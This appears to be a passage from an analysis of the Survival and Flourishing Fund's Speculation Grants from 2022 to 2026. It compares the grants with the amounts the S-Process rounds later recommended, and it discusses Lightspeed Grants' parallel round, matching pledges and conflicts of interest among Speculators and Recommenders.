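SFF publishes each Speculation Grant next to the amount that the following S-Process round recommended for the same project. In the 2025 results, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has a recommendation of $1,607,000, far more than the $215,000 that the Speculators had given it. The Vitalism Charity Project has a recommendation of $220,000 but had received a Speculation Grant of $340,000, so it kept $120,000 more than the Recommenders would have given it.

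The table below makes this comparison for six rounds. The last column gives the total amount above the recommendations and its share of all the Speculation Grants listed. The last three rows use results from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) for the second half of 2023, and from its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

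| Round | Projects with a grant | Total granted | Median grant | Projects above the recommendation | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2022 | 9 | $0.74 million | $50,000 | 5 | $0.14 million (18%) |
| Second half of 2022 | 6 | $0.67 million | $50,000 | 1 | under $0.01 million (1%) |
| First half of 2023 | 11 | $2.17 million | $155,000 | 1 | $0.20 million (9%) |
| Second half of 2023 | 12 | $3.70 million | $262,500 | 7 | $1.73 million (47%) |
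| 2024 | 71 | $4.84 million | $20,000 | 7 | $0.85 million (18%) |
| 2025 | 82 | $7.67 million | $40,000 | 7 | $0.59 million (8%) |

Over the six rounds, about $3.5 million of the $19.8 million listed went beyond what the Recommenders wanted. The rest was an advance.

### What the comparison leaves out

These figures measure how far two groups of grantmakers agreed, not what the projects achieved, which SFF generally does not track. SFF's tables also don't list the Speculator behind any grant or the dates of approval and payment, so you can't tell from them whether the money came quickly.

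Even a large recommendation can have little support among Recommenders, because one keen Recommender is enough to produce it. In 2025, Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, had a $305,000 Speculation Grant and a $667,000 recommendation that at least two Recommenders publicly disendorsed. Judged by the amounts alone, the grant would look like a clear success for whoever backed it.

The amounts also depend on how much the Funders give. SFF expected to recommend $10 million to $20 million in 2025 but recommended $34.3 million. A larger round makes the Speculators look better even if their judgement hasn't changed.

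The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed 24 Speculation Grants, worth $1.7 million, to 20 organisations in the program's first year. The biggest gap is that 11 of those organisations don't appear in the fund's results for the first half of 2022. The nine that do had Speculation Grants totalling $735,000. Four of the nine got a recommendation larger than their grant. Besides the Language Model Safety Fund, these were 1Day Sooner, which speaks for volunteers in medical trials ($75,000, then $500,000), the Topos Institute ($50,000, then $397,000) and Convergent Research ($100,000, then $389,000).

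The other eleven organisations had received $970,000. If the Recommenders thought none of them deserved anything, the excess for that year was about $1.1 million, or 65% of the money, instead of 18%. The true figure is probably between the two, because SFF's results omit some recommendations and a later round may have evaluated some of the eleven.

A grantee's absence from a round's results does not necessarily mean the Recommenders thought poorly of it. The Effective Institutions Project, which advises on AI governance, received three grants totaling $190,000 in the first year and is missing from that round's results. In 2026 the Recommenders supported it with up to $2.2 million, including a pledge to match other donations.

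SFF's own totals for later years have the same gap. Its 2024 figure of $0.85 million exactly equals the excess for the seven projects in the table, so it leaves out any project that got a Speculation Grant and then no recommendation. If 70 such projects had received $20,000 each, the excess would rise to $2.25 million, and its share from 18% to 36%.

### The second half of 2023

Nearly half the Speculation Grant money in this round exceeded the recommendations, by far the highest share of the six rounds. The most striking case is the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program (MATS), which trains AI safety researchers. It had received $885,000 in Speculation Grants, but its recommended amount was $48,000.

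That comparison is too harsh, because Lightspeed Grants was running a round at the same time. It had its own Recommenders but a similar pool of applicants, and Tallinn was the largest Funder of both rounds. Lightspeed recommended $9.6 million, much of it in small sums for individual researchers. It settled its amounts first, and SFF took them into account in its own round to avoid paying for the same work twice. A project that had done well at Lightspeed therefore needed less from SFF, so a low SFF figure might not reflect a low opinion of the project.

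Lightspeed had recommended $297,818 for MATS. Adding SFF's $48,000 gives $345,818, which reduces the excess from $837,000 to about $539,000, still the largest disagreement in the round. A year later, though, a new panel recommended $639,000 for MATS, more than eleven times its Speculation Grant that year.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had a Speculation Grant of $577,000, and SFF's round recommended only $60,000 of Tallinn's money for it. But the round also recommended $769,000 from its other Funder, the Future of Life Institute, and Lightspeed added $226,500, bringing the Centre's recommendations to more than $1 million. SFF still counts $517,000 as excess, because it deducts Speculation Grants only from Tallinn's share. The Centre did end up with that extra money, but it would be wrong to conclude that the Recommenders disliked the Centre.

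SFF's published excess for the round is $2.51 million, but $777,000 of it comes from a $1 million gift Tallinn made on his own to a research group at MIT. Without that $777,000, the excess is the $1.73 million in the table. Excluding the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Oxford China Policy Lab, which the Future of Life Institute also supported well, leaves $1.2 million. That is a third of the Speculation Grant money, so the Speculators and Recommenders still disagreed more than usual.

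Two of the projects, Orthogonal (an AI alignment group) and Wytham Abbey (a conference venue near Oxford), had each received $275,000 but got nothing from SFF's Recommenders. Lightspeed, a second panel, had recommended $493,000 for Orthogonal but only $76,000 for Wytham Abbey.

### A disagreement that lasted

The excess fell to 18% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, partly because the program was now making many small grants, which rarely exceed a recommendation. Grants of $100,000 or more are a fairer test. The Recommenders supported less than the Speculators had given in five of eight such cases in the second half of 2023, five of eleven in 2024 and five of 24 in 2025. The Speculators' large grants came closer to the Recommenders' views in 2025, but that round also had the most money of the three.

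In most of the 2025 cases where speculation grants exceeded the round's later recommendation, the disagreement was over how much to give, not whether to fund the group. The Secure AI Project had $520,000 in speculation grants and a recommendation of $383,000, and the Center for AI Safety had about $434,000 and a recommendation of $289,000. The largest gap in 2024 was more than a disagreement over the amount. The Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab at the Australian National University had $480,000, and the round recommended $32,000.

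Two organisations received more than their recommended amount in both years. The Macrostrategy Research Initiative received $16,000 more and then $20,000 more, and the gap was much wider for the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute.

| | Speculation Grant | Recommended in the round | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $260,000 | $53,000 | $207,000 |
| 2025 | $235,000 | $85,000 | $150,000 |

In those years SFF divided its Recommenders into a Main Track and two themed tracks, Freedom and Fairness. In 2024 the institute's whole recommendation came from the Freedom Track. In 2025 the Main Track recommended all $85,000 and the Freedom Track recommended nothing, although at least two of the Freedom Track's three members were the same as in 2024.

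The Speculators who backed it probably lost budget as a result. If SFF's evaluation run also supported only $53,000 in 2024, the grant's first-dollar value could not exceed $53,000, and the backers would have broken even only if Tallinn had used a normalising factor of nearly 5. The institute still received almost as much the next year, from the same Speculators or others.

They may understand the work better than the panel does, or they may be overrating it. The Recommenders have moved slightly toward their view. In the 2026 round, the Recommenders recommended $126,000 for the institute, though that round also had far more money to give out.

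### From fast money to an entry ticket

By 2024 the Speculation Grant had a second purpose, because a project needed one to be guaranteed consideration in the round. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) rules for 2026, over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Recommenders can "whitelist" an application that has no Speculation Grant, but they rarely do. They have to at least skim every application that has one. SFF expects them to look at the others too, but doesn't require them to review those.

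SFF's results show the change. Nine of the 32 projects listed in the first half of 2022 had a Speculation Grant, as did 10 of the 34 that SFF's own round recommended in the second half of 2023. The figure rose to 71 of 80 in 2024 and 82 of 88 in 2025, so SFF's 95% must refer mainly to the recent rounds.

Many of the grants shrank to match. In 2024, 40 of the 71 were for exactly $10,000 or $20,000, and nobody on the list received less than $10,000. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, got $10,000 and was then recommended for $522,000. The Tarbell Fellowship, a journalism program, got $10,000 and then $520,000. It's hard to believe that either urgently needed the $10,000, which mattered because a place in the round came with it.

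The settlement formula also favours small grants, because it values the first dollars a project receives, which are normally the most useful. In the earlier example, Ann gave successive $10,000 portions of funding for the lab 20, 14 and 8 points. If 20 points is the highest value in the round, a $10,000 grant has a first-dollar value of $10,000, while a $30,000 grant has a first-dollar value of $21,000, or 70 cents per dollar. A Speculator who wants to protect a budget therefore does better with three small grants to good projects than with one large grant to any of them.

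The program continued to make large, early grants. In 2024, eleven grants of $100,000 or more made up $3.4 million of the $4.84 million total, including $1.12 million for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on AI policy. In 2025, only 18 of the 82 grants were for exactly $10,000 or $20,000, and the median grant doubled. The Speculators were using one form both to screen most applicants at low cost and to give a few substantial early funding.

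The 2025 round also turned some Speculation Grants into matching pledges, which pay out only when the recipient raises money elsewhere. Recipients chose the rate, from 25 cents to $4 for each outside dollar. By the time SFF announced the results, $0.88 million of the $7.67 million in Speculation Grants was in matching pledges. These pledges can help a charity persuade other donors, but they don't provide immediate cash for expenses such as salaries.

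The program needed more people and money to act as a filter. By February 2025 it had about twice as many Speculators as at the start and five times the budget. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a typical Speculator had a budget of $400,000 and the average was around $500,000, so a few people must have had considerably more.

The filter makes sense for the Recommenders, since twelve people can't study every application. But projects that no Speculator likes usually drop out without the panel judging them, so nobody can count the good ones that the Speculators missed. A project now needs an enthusiast at each stage, though one per stage is still enough.

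The change's effect on charities in an emergency is less clear. They can still apply at any time, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund tells applicants that their chances are generally best while a round is open, and a charity's funder can fail between rounds.

In 2026 SFF added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, and let Speculators direct an application to one of them. It expected to announce the results of those rounds by the end of November. SFF's home page lists about 115 recommendations from the Main Round but doesn't show the Speculation Grants separately. The recommendations total $63.6 million, compared with an estimate of $14 million to $28 million. Some are very small, such as $4,000 for Viva City Galactic and $5,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality. If the smallest Speculation Grant was again $10,000, projects like these probably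 received more from a Speculator than the panel recommended.

### What participants and outsiders have written

SFF's program page, round announcements and FAQ contain no formal evaluation of Speculation Grants. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a breakdown of the 2025 round on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorted 89 organisations by field based on a brief look at their websites. It shows where the money went but doesn't assess whether the grants were good.

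Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been both a Speculator and a Recommender, has written the fullest account by a participant. In *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024), he wrote that he had worked on the panel well beyond the required hours and still could not seriously investigate all the promising applications, so he relied heavily on heuristics. There were more than twice as many applications as in 2021, when he had struggled to find enough good ones. Most of the 2024 applicants did not make his cut, even though they had already passed a first selection.

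Any recommendation in the tables above might come from a careful study of an organisation or from a tired person's quick impression of it. When a Speculator who knows a project well disagrees with a Recommender who has only skimmed its application, the Speculator may well be right.

Mowshowitz similarly advised donors that the best places to give are the ones they know about and others don't, because the obvious opportunities probably already have funding. That is a good reason to give individuals their own budgets, but it fits less well with a settlement that rewards them for agreeing with a panel.

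He also warned against asking only what one more dollar would do, because this rewards organisations that put their best work at risk and penalises those that run lean or protect their core activities. Recommenders in the S-Process are also asked about the next dollar, so the warning applies there too. A charity that had kept a reserve in case a funder like FTX failed could look less deserving than one that hadn't.

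Mowshowitz offered one of the few pieces of evidence about results from outside the grant process. He wrote that he had confirmed, from private information, that the Effective Institutions Project had helped improve safety practices at a major AI lab. Readers can't check this, and he did not connect it to any particular grant.

His post also describes how FTX's collapse hurt Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation on SFF's lists. FTX had sued Lightcone, which made it very hard for Lightcone to raise money until the two sides settled, and the settlement was expensive. Lightcone received Speculation Grants of $250,000 in the second half of 2023 and $420,000 in 2024. The rounds recommended $410,000 and $513,500, so both grants were advances. SFF doesn't give its reasons for the grants, but early money is more useful to an organisation that can't raise funds elsewhere.

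By the following year, the shortage was of money rather than good projects. After a third turn as a Recommender, Mowshowitz (2025) reported in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that there were even more strong applications and that many of the organisations were outgrowing what SFF could support.

### Overlapping roles

Mowshowitz disclosed a conflict of interest over Lightcone: he sat on the board of the Center for Applied Rationality, his writing appears on LessWrong, and he had long known the people involved. Such ties are common in a field this small. Habryka, Mowshowitz and David Kristoffersson are all named Speculators, and the organisations they lead received Speculation Grants in 2024: $420,000 for Habryka's Lightcone, $10,000 for Mowshowitz's Balsa Research and $20,000 for a project at Kristoffersson's Convergence Analysis. SFF does not publish who approved these grants, and nothing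 in its results suggests that any of the three had a part in funding his own organisation.

The one specific safeguard in SFF's public rules is that a Speculator who is also a Recommender is recused when SFF values that person's grants. The rules don't cover a Speculator who wants to fund an employer, a friend or a fellow Speculator. SFF also gives Speculators separate instructions, which may contain other rules.

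Five of the nine Recommenders SFF named in 2025 were also on its list of named Speculators: Mowshowitz, Nate Soares, Bálint Gyevnár, Irene Solaiman and Nell Watson. SFF's rules mention no recusal for the recommendations it publishes. A Recommender who had already backed a project as a Speculator could therefore raise the published figure for it, which would make the Speculators appear to agree with the panel more than they did.
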